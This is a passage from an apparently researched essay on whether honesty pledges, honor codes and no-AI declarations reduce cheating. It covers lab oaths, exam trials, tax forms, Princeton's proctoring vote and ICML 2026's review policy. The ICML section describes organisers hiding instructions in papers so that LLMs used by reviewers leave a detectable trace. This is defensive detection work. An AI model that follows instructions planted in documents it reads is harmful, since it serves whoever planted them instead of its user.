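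Retyping the oath worked about as well as ticking a box, with compliance of 86.7% and 85.8%. Retyping seemed to help much more with the best oath, whose modelled effect was 12.6 points when people retyped it and 5.0 when they ticked a box. Part of that gap is probably noise, because when the researchers split the no-oath group in the same way, its two halves differed by 2.4 points even though nobody in it had typed or ticked anything.

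In *Honesty pledges*, Peer, Mazar and colleagues looked more closely at the effort involved in making a pledge. They ran four online experiments with over 5,000 participants, using a version of the matrix task. Some participants first promised to claim a solution only after "verifying carefully" that two numbers added up to 10. In the third experiment, people who copied out the pledge claimed slightly fewer solutions than people who only agreed to it (d = 0.11). Adding a signature made no clear difference.

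Copying the pledge helped people remember it. About 95% of those who copied it could later recognise some of its wording, compared with about two thirds of those who didn't. But better memory didn't explain the difference in claims, which counts against the theory that copying works by making people pay attention.

The fourth experiment tested whether the effect lasts. Participants attempted 15 puzzles, watched a five-minute video about daydreaming and attempted 15 more. Some took the pledge again after the video.

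| Pledge | Puzzles claimed before the video | Puzzles claimed after the video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 41.3% |
| Ticked once | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| Ticked again after the video | 33.4% | 31.3% |
| Copied once | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Copied again after the video | 28.2% | 28.8% |

(The figures before the video combine people who took the same pledge once or twice, since their treatment was identical up to then.)

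People who ticked a box once gradually claimed more, and by the last few puzzles they claimed almost as much as people who had made no pledge. Ticking the box again mostly prevented this increase. Copying out the pledge had a more lasting effect, and copying it again added almost nothing.

Some of these reductions may reflect fewer mistakes rather than less lying. In the first experiment, one group had to enter the two numbers and earned money only for correct answers. They gained nothing by exaggerating, yet they claimed to have solved 37% of the puzzles when they had solved 30%. People who could cheat claimed 48%. So roughly two fifths of the apparent cheating in that experiment may have been error, and a promise to check carefully could reduce errors without making anyone more honest.

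These figures come from the preprint. The journal version, *How pledges reduce dishonesty*, appeared in July 2024, and the journal published a corrigendum that September. Dan Ariely is one of the paper's four authors and one of the megastudy's many authors. Both teams preregistered their main studies and posted the data publicly, and Zickfeld alone analyzed the megastudy's data.

There is little evidence on how well pledges work over longer periods. Peer and Feldman's *Honesty pledges for the behaviorally-based regulation of dishonesty* (2021) tested pledges with and without fines over repeated decisions. Ethical Systems' *Do Honesty Pledges Work?* reports that the effect of a pledge showed no sign of fading over about two weeks. A conference reviewer might face a similar delay between accepting a no-AI policy and writing the last review, but a novelist who promises a publisher not to use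 AI may have to keep that promise for a year or more.

### Why some experiments find no effect

Cagala and colleagues' results seem to contradict the megastudy. Among 691 people who could gain by lying, 32.5% of those who signed nothing cheated, compared with 31.1% of those who acknowledged ethical principles and 31.3% of those who promised to follow the rules.

But the two studies are compatible. Across the two declarations, signing reduced the share of cheaters by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 6-point increase to an 8.5-point reduction. The megastudy's oaths reduced the share of people who misreported by about 6.5 points on average, which falls inside that interval. An experiment with 691 people can't reliably distinguish an average oath from one that has no effect. The result is evidence against an effect as large as that of the megastudy's best oath,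 which reduced misreporting by nearly 13 points, at least for declarations like these.

These declarations were also likely to be weak. Participants signed on arrival and then spent 15 minutes on a survey about German inheritance tax before they had a chance to cheat. Neither declaration mentioned reporting a number truthfully, although one referred to "the rules described in the instructions". Those instructions asked people to enter the number they had drawn, but also said that anyone who entered a five would receive €5. Someone looking for an excuse could have read this as an offer of €5 for entering a five, whatever number they had drawn.

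Work by Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues suggests that an oath has more effect when the instructions call a false message a lie. In their 2018 experiment, which Cagala and colleagues describe, one player sent information to another and could gain by lying. Some senders first signed an oath, upon their honor, to tell the truth throughout. The oath didn't change how often they lied when the instructions used neutral language. But with only about 60 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in the neutral version.

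Oaths may also work better when no one can see the lie. In a large online experiment in 2019, Christoph Schild and colleagues had some people promise that their information was true. The promise reduced the estimated probability of dishonesty by 8 percentage points when the experimenters couldn't observe cheating, but had no clear effect when they could. Perhaps people who cheat while observed care too little about honesty for a promise to change their behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because oaths had some effect in the megastudy, where experimenters could also see who had lied.

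### An oath to another person

A recent experiment in Lyon found much larger effects. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, had students play a game in which an adviser sees three cards, each of which may have a star. The adviser reports the number of stars to an investor, who decides whether to invest. The computer then picks one card, and the investment succeeds if that card has a star. Advisers earn 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 if not, so they have a strong reason to exaggerate.

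All advisers had instructions to report the true number. In three versions of the experiment, they also had to type an oath swearing upon their honor to behave honestly and always tell the truth. Everyone played 18 rounds, with partners rematched at random.

Without an oath, 9.2% of advisers told the truth in every round. That share rose to 39.7% when advisers took an oath that investors didn't know about, and to 74.0% when investors knew about it. The share of false announcements fell from 52.3% without an oath to 27.7% with a private oath and 10.8% with a public one. Each condition had only about 75 advisers, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

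In another version of the private oath, someone who knew nothing about the experiment handed out the payments in envelopes, so the researchers couldn't connect a lie to a named person. Almost the same share of advisers (38.7%) always told the truth, so fear of being identified doesn't seem to explain why the private oath worked.

The results provide some support for both main explanations of why people keep promises. The oath had an effect even when the investor never heard about it, which guilt about disappointing someone who expects honesty would not explain. This fits Vanberg's view that people dislike breaking their word. The public oath had an additional effect, which fits the guilt explanation, since investors who know about an oath presumably expect more honesty.

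The kind of lie also changed. An adviser who falsely claims three stars risks exposure, because the computer might pick a blank card. An adviser who falsely claims two can blame a blank card on bad luck. Among advisers who lied at least once, those under a private oath made the exposable kind of false claim 15.9% of the time when they could, compared with 27.8% for those without an oath. They made the deniable kind about as often as before, at 63%. Kingsuwankul and colleagues propose that breaking an oath has a fixed psychological cost, plus an extra cost if the lie could be exposed:

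cost = α + β (if the lie could be exposed)

On their account, α is larger for public oaths, while β comes from the liar's own wish to avoid definite proof of having broken the oath and doesn't depend on who is watching. This is plausible, but liars with and without an oath are hard to compare. Nine in ten advisers lied at least once without an oath, compared with six in ten under the private oath. Those who still lied may have differed in other ways from those the oath stopped.

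If the finding is right, it weakens the case for no-AI declarations, because undisclosed AI use is often easy to deny. A writer can attribute a suspicious phrase to habit, and a reviewer can say that a chatbot only checked the grammar. An oath might discourage people from submitting a story written entirely by AI but do less to stop them from hiding heavy AI editing.

The oath also made investors more trusting. In the first round, 95.3% of investors who knew about an oath invested after a claim of three stars, compared with 78.9% of those who didn't know of one. This is a risk for disclosure rules, since readers who believe declarations will also believe the false ones. In later rounds, investors relied more on advisers' past honesty.

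Several differences may explain why this effect was so much bigger than the megastudy's. Most advisers lied when they hadn't taken an oath, so there was far more lying to prevent. They also made their promise in a laboratory, and cheating meant deceiving another student, while the megastudy's participants were at home and cheated by underpaying a charity. Some advisers may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to be honest, which the anonymous payments wouldn't have prevented. An oath "upon my honor" had a large effect in Lyon and hardly any in the megastudy, so it would be premature to conclude that appeals to honor don't work.

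### Oaths in groups

People who sign something for a company usually have colleagues who benefit if they are dishonest. Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, studied a similar situation with 712 participants, most of whom played in groups of three. Each group watched the same video of a die roll, chatted online for up to five minutes and then reported the number individually. Reporting a five paid the most. Without an oath, more than 90% of people lied.

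When each person's pay depended only on their own report, a mandatory oath reduced lying by about 18 percentage points. In another version, group members earned nothing unless all three reported the same number, so an honest member would have cost the other two their money. The oath reduced lying by only about 9 points in that version, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

Making the oath voluntary appeared to work better than requiring it. The voluntary oath reduced lying by a further 20 points with separate pay and 19 points with shared pay, although only 71% of people accepted it. Kingsuwankul suggests that people feel more bound by a promise they chose to make. However, the sessions with the mandatory group oath took place in late 2021 and those with the voluntary oath in 2024, so the students may have differed in other ways. A voluntary declaration would also be awkward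 as an AI disclosure rule, because the people who most want to hide their AI use could decline it.

### Small stakes and anonymous participants

Participants in the megastudy could have earned at most £1.20 from sorting numbers, and so could have gained at most 42p by lying. Cagala and colleagues offered €5 for a lie, and the maximum bonus in Peer and colleagues' last experiment was £3. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a literary prize or a publication that helps someone get a job.

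The megastudy includes a small test of whether stakes matter, because people who earned more could also gain more by lying. They complied almost exactly as much as people who earned less (r = −0.02). But the possible gains were only a few pence and varied little, so we can't tell whether an oath adds a fixed amount to people's aversion to lying or increases it proportionally. That difference would matter a great deal at high stakes.

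These experiments could underestimate or overestimate the effect of an honesty declaration. They may underestimate it because participants were anonymous, so no colleague or employer would hear about a lie, and because the experiments, like those on the position of a signature, left out the declaration's legal effect. They may overestimate it because participants knew that researchers were studying them, and about half of those in the megastudy guessed its purpose. If some behaved well because they thought it was expected, the oath would have less effect on a busy author filling in a submission form.

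Shaul Shalvi, a behavioral economist who wrote a commentary on the megastudy, told Scientific American that researchers should test how well the effective oaths work in other cultures and in the field before officials try them in randomised trials (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). Zickfeld said the team was discussing one such test with a local hospital, to see whether an oath would get more people to return borrowed medical equipment.

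## Do pledges and honor codes work in exams, insurance and tax returns?

Outside the laboratory, asking people to declare their honesty has usually made no measurable difference, and in one university exam it doubled cheating. The American and British governments report large gains from declarations on official forms, but the British form also threatened prosecution, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from the promise. Colleges with honor codes seem to have less cheating, but these codes involve more than a promise. For example, they also involve students reporting each other, which has largely stopped working at Princeton.

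### Copying in a German exam

*Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) studied undergraduates taking multiple-choice exams in Germany. Students who attended the same lectures will give many of the same answers, including some of the same wrong ones, but their answers will match more often if one copies from the other. The researchers therefore compared how similar answers were between students who sat next to each other and between students who didn't, and treated any extra similarity between neighbors as a sign of copying. This method misses anyone who used hidden notes or a phone.

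Under normal monitoring, at least 7.7% of neighboring pairs copied, and pairs of weaker students copied more. Close monitoring eliminated copying. Friends who revise together may also sit together and make the same mistakes, but closer monitoring wouldn't remove those mistakes, so the result helps to show that the method detects copying.

Other students signed a declaration before the exam that began "I hereby declare that I will not use unauthorized materials during the exam" and also ruled out giving or receiving help. These students copied twice as much as the control group. If the control group copied at the normal rate, that would be about 15% of pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019) traced the increase to students of below-average ability.

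The researchers think the declaration weakened the social norm of academic integrity by making cheating seem common to students who had expected their classmates to be honest. If so, a declaration should do less damage where people already believe cheating is common.

This explanation is less secure than the result itself, because it rests on separate experiments that Cagala and colleagues describe only as suggestive. *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), a laboratory study by the same economists, reported a similar finding: a declaration with a moral message made people more truthful, while one that threatened punishment made them less truthful. Referees questioned the study's statistical power and whether participants were guessing what the experimenters wanted. The team redesigned the experiment, and neither effect appeared in the published version. The exam result also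 needs to be repeated before universities conclude that declarations generally do harm.

One other hint of a declaration backfiring in the field comes from the British local authority's 2012 test. Moving the declaration to the top of a form for claiming a tax discount may have increased fraud, though the difference wasn't significant.

Precise wording evidently doesn't guarantee a good result. The German declaration named the forbidden acts, as did the most effective oaths in the online test of 21.

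### Honor statements and warnings

*Do academic honesty statements work?* (Alm, Button and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent exam trial in which randomly chosen college students read and acknowledged an honesty statement. Their exam scores weren't significantly different from other students' scores. If the statement had stopped students from gaining marks by cheating, their scores should have been lower. However, scores would barely change if few students cheated or if cheating didn't help them, and Alm and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible.

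*Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) measured cheating more directly. The researchers ran the online final exam for a free algorithms course taken by engineering students in India. Top scorers would get an interview for an internship at Microsoft Research India. The researchers checked answers to a written question for plagiarism. They also posted the exam questions on a decoy website that anyone searching for a question's exact text would find. The site's button for showing the answer only produced a fake timeout.

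The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One got no extra instructions. Another typed out an honor code, promising not to visit other websites or get help. The third typed out a warning about the consequences of cheating, including suspension of their course account. The table shows the share of students the researchers caught cheating.

| | August 2014 (404 students) | February 2015 (199 students) |
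|---|---|---|
| No statement | 34% | 26% |
| Honor code | 25% | 26% |
| Warning | 15% | 13% |

The honor code's 9-point advantage in the first exam could easily be luck, and it vanished in the second. Across both exams, the cheating rate was roughly 32% with no statement, 26% with the honor code and 15% with the warning. The combined gap between the code and the warning is unlikely to be chance, although neither exam was large enough to establish it alone. In a similar experiment with 2,378 people doing a paid survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the warning again roughly halved cheating, while the honor code made little difference.

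Cheating didn't help the students much. In the first exam, cheaters averaged 30% and everyone else averaged 40%. Two students answered a question about finding a safe path through a network by copying a passage on cowbirds from an ornithology journal, apparently because it was the top search result for "risky edges". If cheating often helps this little, exam scores are a poor way to detect it, which weakens the null result from Alm and colleagues.

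Dench and Joyce (2022), in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, found that telling students their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect. Telling students they had been caught and were on a watch list reduced their later attempts to cheat by at least 65%. The researchers didn't punish anybody, so this reduction came from the warning alone and may not last once students learn that nothing happens to cheaters.

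Many colleges combine a promise of honesty with a threat of punishment in the same statement. Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, studied 8,465 online exams, some of which began with an integrity statement. Software recorded each student through a webcam and scored the exam for suspicious behavior, though noise from a dog caused one high score. Scores were lower when the exam included the statement. But the statement also warned of a failing grade, a formal report and a possible suspension, and the button that students clicked said only "Yes (I understand)". The result is therefore better evidence that warnings reduce suspicious behavior among monitored students than that promises do.

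Warnings sometimes fail too. In a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues (cited by Ariail and colleagues), students who, just before an exam, read a handout on the legal and professional consequences of cheating cheated as much as other students.

### Insurance claims and tax returns

Researchers and government agencies have also tested declarations on forms where lying saves or earns people money. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial on Guatemala's tax website, and another team worked with a large Nordic insurer. Peer and colleagues describe an American trial with companies that sell to the federal government and a British one with businesses filing value-added tax (VAT) returns.

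| Trial | What people signed or agreed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 627,242 taxpayers | "I will fill out this form honestly" | No significant change in tax declared |
| Nordic insurer, 5,704 customers making claims | A signature at the beginning of the claim | No significant change in signs of fraud |
| US federal vendors | "I promise that the information I am providing is true and accurate" | Median reported sales $445 higher, and $1.59 million more in fees in one quarter |
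| UK, 1.5 million VAT customers | The information will be correct and complete, and false information may lead to penalties and prosecution | £200 million more tax in 12 months |

The Guatemalan trial is the only one of the four that tested a promise and a threat separately. Before reaching their tax form, taxpayers had to complete a CAPTCHA in a pop-up window. For some, the window also contained the honesty declaration, with a box for their name. Others read that 5,060 taxpayers had faced legal proceedings in early 2014, or saw one of four other messages, including one that asked them to choose between being an honest taxpayer "who declares truthfully" and a busy one "who declares quickly". None of the six messages reliably changed how much tax people declared.

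Kettle and colleagues based the declaration partly on the insurance study whose data later turned out to be fabricated, and the large effect reported there didn't appear in Guatemala. The researchers had planned to rely on first visits, because people who came back could see a different message each time. On first visits, people who signed declared about 1% less than the control group (95% confidence interval from roughly 3% less to 1% more). Across all visits, they declared about 4% more (interval from just below zero to about 8%). The trial doesn't quite rule out a 4% increase, which would be very valuable to a tax office.

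The website gave every message the same chance of appearing, but the group that had to sign the declaration submitted 529,397 forms, about 10% fewer than the control group's 585,872. Some taxpayers may have avoided the declaration by closing or reloading the page when it asked for a signature. If these were the less honest ones, their absence would have made the declaration look more effective than it was.

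Kettle and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. People hurry through a CAPTCHA, and this one was separate from the tax form. A typed name may also feel less binding than a handwritten signature. The threat failed along with the promise, which suggests that the setting was at least part of the problem. The people who file may also be fairly honest already, since Guatemala rarely prosecutes anyone for failing to declare.

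Rosenbaum and colleagues, whose review of 63 studies Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite, found that some people always cheat, some never do, and the rest respond to circumstances, especially monitoring and their own reluctance to lie. This supports the idea that a declaration's effect depends on who makes it, since it can change behavior only in the last group. That might explain why an appeal to honor reduced theft from newspaper boxes in one experiment, while a similar appeal in another failed to get people who were already evading a TV license fee to pay it.

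The researchers working with the Nordic insurer tested the early signature, a message about how other people behave and a message about solidarity, alone and in every combination. None of these reduced the signs of fraud on any of five measures, but customers who received them wrote longer descriptions of their losses, which suggests they noticed what they were shown. As with the studies of signature position, though, a signature at the start may add little if customers already expect to confirm their claim at the end.

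The British result was about £133 per customer, for a one-off cost of £8,000. This is good evidence that adding the text to a tax return is worthwhile. But the text also mentions penalties and prosecution, and the agency did not test either part alone, so the result is poor evidence about promises.

The American trial is better evidence for the effect of a promise, since its wording contained no threat. But Peer and colleagues point out that in field trials like these, it isn't always clear whether the form already ended with a veracity statement. The vendors also had a continuing relationship with the government, and some may have taken the new line as a sign that someone would soon check their figures.

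### Honor codes as institutions

At some colleges with honor codes, students must report classmates who break the rules, and a committee of students judges the cases. In return, the college may let students take exams unsupervised.

Much of the evidence for honor codes comes from surveys. In the 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño asked students at many American colleges about their own cheating. Students at colleges with honor codes admitted to less of it. Students' beliefs about how their peers behaved predicted admitted cheating even better than honor codes did, which fits Cagala and colleagues' explanation of the German exam results.

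Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues point out that surveys like these can't show whether an honor code reduces cheating or makes students more ashamed to admit it.

A comparison between colleges can't isolate the effect of a pledge, because colleges with codes also differ from others in other ways that affect cheating. Students who dislike cheating may be more likely to apply to them. Assessment can differ too. A recent graduate of Haverford College, which has had a code since 1897, told the broadcaster WHYY that he "never really had exams" and did final projects in his own time. Penalties also vary. Until 2023, the University of Virginia's honor committee could punish students only by expelling them, as it did in 1971 to a student who had stolen cans of Coke from a vending machine.

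*Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, a field study of 296 students, tested whether students behave better when their teachers trust them. It was prompted by a recent practice of telling students, just before an unsupervised exam, that they are trusted to act with integrity. Four university classes took either a supervised exam or one of three kinds of unsupervised exam, and students in the unsupervised exams cheated significantly more. With only four classes, differences between the classes could explain some of the gap, but the result gives little support to the idea that trust can replace supervision.

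### Princeton and Stanford bring back supervision

Princeton University stopped supervising exams in 1893, when it introduced its Honor Code. On 11 May 2026 the faculty voted, with one person opposed, to supervise all in-class exams from 1 July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*).

The code had required students to report cheating they saw. Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, argued in his proposal that this no longer worked. Students can now cheat more easily by using AI on a small device, which is hard for anyone sitting nearby to notice. Those who do notice often fear that other students will shame them or publish their personal details online, so many report anonymously, which makes cases hard to follow up. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* quotes his conclusion that if only students are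 present and they won't report, "there is no check against misconduct during assessments".

The available surveys are better evidence for his point about reporting than for how much cheating took place in exams. *The Daily Princetonian*, the student newspaper, surveyed 501 graduating seniors in 2025. According to an Inside Higher Ed article republished by AACRAO, an association of American college registrars and admissions officers, 30% admitted to cheating at least once, and about 28% had used ChatGPT on an assignment that prohibited it, more than double the previous year's share. The first figure covers cheating of any kind and the second only assignments, so neither measures cheating in exams, whether supervised or unsupervised.

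About 45% of the seniors knew of a violation that they had chosen not to report, while 0.4%, or around two of the 501, had reported one.

Isaac Bernstein, who chairs the student government's academics committee, surveyed 806 students and found that 50.1% favored supervised exams and 44.9% opposed them. Current and former student chairs of the Honor Committee endorsed the proposal.

The code had relied on the lying cost c and on a chance of detection p that came from other students. Princeton has kept the promise but changed the source of p to the supervisors. Students "will remain bound by the Honor Code", and the student-run committee will still judge violations. The supervisors won't intervene during an exam, but they will report suspected cheating under their own names and be available as witnesses.

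Nobody knows how much students would have cheated without the pledge, so it may have had some effect. But the faculty and the students who had run the system evidently didn't think a promise was enough once classmates stopped enforcing it.

Stanford University has moved in the same direction more gradually. Its faculty introduced supervision for some in-person exams in 2023, although students largely opposed it. They worried that it would make the campus more hostile and that supervisors might watch Black and brown students more closely. In April 2026, after a pilot, the Faculty Senate voted to allow supervision of in-person exams, whereas Princeton's rule requires it.

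AI isn't the only reason colleges have started supervising exams. The economics department at Middlebury College decided to supervise its exams in 2014, before ChatGPT existed. A proposal to supervise exams across the whole college failed in December 2025.

Supervision can also protect honest students. Randolph College in Virginia, which has an honor code, lets students choose to take exams in a supervised room. Holly Tatum, a psychology professor there, says many like to do so because nobody can then accuse them of cheating. A pledge can't give them this protection, because dishonest students sign it too.

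But supervisors can watch students only in the exam room, and even there they may struggle to monitor a class of 600. The Princeton seniors who used ChatGPT against the rules did so on assignments, where a teacher often has little evidence beyond the student's word.

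## Do people who promise not to use AI keep the promise?

Many people who promise not to use AI use it anyway, and outsiders can prove this in only a few cases. More than a fifth of the ICML 2026 reviewers who worked under a no-AI policy admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used an LLM, but the organisers caught fewer than 5%. The policy still seems to have reduced AI use, but nobody has measured how much of the reduction came from the promise and how much from the threat of having a paper rejected.

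### The violations at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains why the next conference offered a choice. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use LLMs. The organisers expected less resistance to the ban (Policy A) if most reviewers under it had chosen it.

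*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 2,726 chose the ban on LLMs, 5,711 chose the permissive Policy B and 8,387 would accept either. The organisers didn't put anyone who preferred Policy B under the ban, but they imposed it on 486 reviewers who joined late. Authors who wanted their own paper reviewed without LLMs also had to be willing to review under the ban, so some reviewers probably accepted it without agreeing with it.

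To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers where an LLM would read them but a person normally wouldn't see them. If a reviewer gave a paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review, the review would usually contain a recognisable trace. Someone then checked every match by hand. The chance of wrongly matching even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban was about 1 in 10,000.

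The organisers found and deleted 795 violating reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing because ICML requires each submission to supply one of its authors as a reviewer. The organisers rejected their 497 submissions, about 2% of the total. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues report that some reviewers wrote in to accept responsibility.

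They also described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. The 795 make up 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban, so the check caught nearly 5% of them.

The 5% figure is a lower bound. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could easily remove the trace by rewording the chatbot's answer. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It mostly caught people who pasted in an answer without changing it much. The 455 people caught in half or fewer of their reviews may have broken the rule in others too, since someone who used a chatbot for five reviews and reworded four of them could be caught in only one.

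### How much did the ban change?

Kim and colleagues also estimated LLM use by surveying reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the conference's decisions were final, and by running a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Measure | Ban (Policy A) | Limited use allowed (Policy B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden trace | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews the detector classed as AI-written or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |
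| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |

Only the middle row compares similar people. It comes from a randomised trial with 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B. In the other two rows, people who dislike LLMs were more likely to be under the ban, so part of the gap would exist even without the ban.

In the trial, the ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI writing by about 13 percentage points, a relative drop of about a fifth. With 500 reviews from each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But reviewers in both groups had agreed to follow whichever policy they got, so the trial compares two rules and can't show what a promise adds to a rule.

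The penalty also makes it harder to tell why reviewers complied. Besides rejecting a reviewer's own papers, the organisers could give other conferences and journals the names of people who had violated ethics standards, according to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*. In the terms used earlier, the ban came with a large S. Among surveyed reviewers who hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% cited compliance with the policy as a reason. That suggests the rule mattered, but they could have complied either to keep a promise or to avoid losing a paper.

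The detector classed 47.8% of the reviews of Policy A papers as AI-written or mixed, more than twice the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted in the survey to using an LLM. Even if it correctly flagged every review by the people who admitted it, it must also have flagged about a third of everyone else's. Some of those reviews may have been within the rules, because the ban allowed grammar checkers, and some grammar checkers now rewrite whole sentences with an LLM. But a third seems like a lot to explain that way.

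The survey figure is probably too low. Kim and colleagues excluded the people ICML had caught. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and area chairs (who oversee reviewers) responded, and those with awards for excellent reviewing were overrepresented. Reviewers who had broken a promise also had reason to ignore the survey or answer falsely, even though it was anonymous.

Reviewers who had chosen the ban seem to have kept to it better. The detector classed 59% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47% for reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and ended up under the ban. But people who choose a no-AI policy tend to be people who wouldn't have used AI anyway, and the 12-point gap is no bigger than I would expect from that alone. I therefore don't read it as support for the idea from the Lyon group experiment that people are more likely to keep a promise they make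 voluntarily.

Many of the reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use blamed their workload. One described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". These reviewers seem more likely to have meant to keep their promise than to have planned to break it. Their explanation also suggests that giving each reviewer fewer papers would improve compliance. This would lower b, the gain from cheating, without requiring more honest reviewers or better detection.

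### Asking survey workers not to use AI

Researchers who pay people online for answers have the same problem as ICML, and some have tested whether asking people not to use LLMs helps. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups and had them summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Some workers got no request about LLMs, some got an indirect request to summarise "in your own words", and others got a direct request not to use LLMs. The researchers also made copying harder for some groups by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

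The table shows what happened when nothing prevented workers from copying the text.

| Request | Estimated LLM use | Workers who admitted using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 3.0% |

The direct request lowered estimated use only slightly in this version of the task, and with about 80 people in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance. Across all three versions, estimated use averaged about 24% without the request and 19% with it, which is better evidence of a real effect. Combining the request with an obstacle to copying lowered estimated use to about 16%.

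The direct request seems to have had much more effect on what workers admitted. That pattern didn't hold throughout the experiment (admissions rose when copying and pasting was disabled), so it may be partly a fluke. But other evidence suggests that workers hid their use. Of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used an LLM, for example because they had pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

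Nobody in that experiment made a promise. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) came closer to testing one, by asking 50 people in a Prolific survey about drones to "agree to complete this survey without AI assistance". None of them showed signs of using an LLM, compared with four of the 50 people (8%) who took the ordinary version. That difference is too small to show that the agreement worked.

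The result might also depend heavily on who takes part. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin suspected 83.7% of participants of using LLMs in the ordinary version. They didn't test the agreement there, which would have been a harder test because many participants seemed to be answering at random or filling in the survey in coordinated groups.

The request had a much clearer effect on AI agents, which can operate a web browser and fill in a survey on their own. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three agents on the same survey, each 30 times with the request and 30 times without it. Claude's agent completed 17 surveys without the request and none with it. Perplexity's completed 21 without it and seven with it, each time choosing an option to indicate that it could not guarantee it wouldn't use AI. Gemini's completed none in either version. A no-AI declaration on a web form may therefore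 prevent some cheating by causing agents to leave the form unfinished, at least while developers train them to behave this way, but it does not stop a person from copying the questions into a chat window.

### Job applicants and students

The largest experiments on no-AI instructions involve job applicants, but they rely on applicants to report their own AI use. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, tested three warnings on 5,675 applicants in 2024. One mentioned consequences, another appealed to fairness, and the third encouraged applicants to answer authentically so that they would get a job that suited them. All three reduced the share of applicants who said they had used AI, and limited evidence suggested that the warning about consequences worked best.

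The researchers tested that warning again in 2025 on 3,356 applicants. It described AI tools as "strictly prohibited" and said that using them could lead to further review of an applicant's answers. According to HR Reporter's *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?*, admitted use fell from over 23% to about 10%. The warning didn't make applicants think the process was less fair.

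A pledge seems to reduce the use of outside help. Talogy, which sells hiring assessments, asked candidates to confirm at the start that they wouldn't use AI, search engines or other outside help. HRTechEdge's *Recruiters Fear GenAI Cheating, But Candidates Say Otherwise* reports that the share who admitted getting outside help was 13% with the pledge and 28% without it, among more than 2,000 people. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a vendor and the article doesn't mention random assignment.

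Even a perfectly randomised version would rely on self-reports, as the surveys on honor codes do. A pledge or warning gives applicants more to lose by admitting AI use, so it could halve the number who admit it without changing how many use AI. I doubt this explains the whole drop, but these studies can't rule it out.

Most of the direct evidence on students is about their intentions. In a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to (*Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, Times Higher Education, 2026). *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) similarly found that students at a selective American college intended to use AI less under stricter policies. People tend to overestimate how well they will behave, so the share who would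 comply is probably below 67%.

A computer science course at UT Austin requires students to initial and sign a form that prohibits AI on assignments, quizzes and exams. According to the form, AI tools caused cheating on the course to rise from 2–3% of students to more than 10%. That increase explains why the instructor wanted a form, but we can't tell whether the form reduces cheating without figures for students who didn't sign it.

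Two registered trials may provide better evidence. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) will test whether moral persuasion and penalties reduce LLM use in paid surveys. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* randomly assigns people to one of three instructions about AI and compares the AI use they admit with what a detector finds. That comparison could show how much of the instructions' effect on admitted use reflects a change in actual use.

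### What counts as using AI?

Someone can break a no-AI promise without realising it. ICML tolerated "inadvertent use" in web searches, but search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, and a reviewer who reads one on purpose is no longer using it inadvertently. It is even harder to say whether translation breaks the promise. A reviewer who writes notes in Korean and translates them with software has done all the judging personally, yet an LLM may have written every English sentence.

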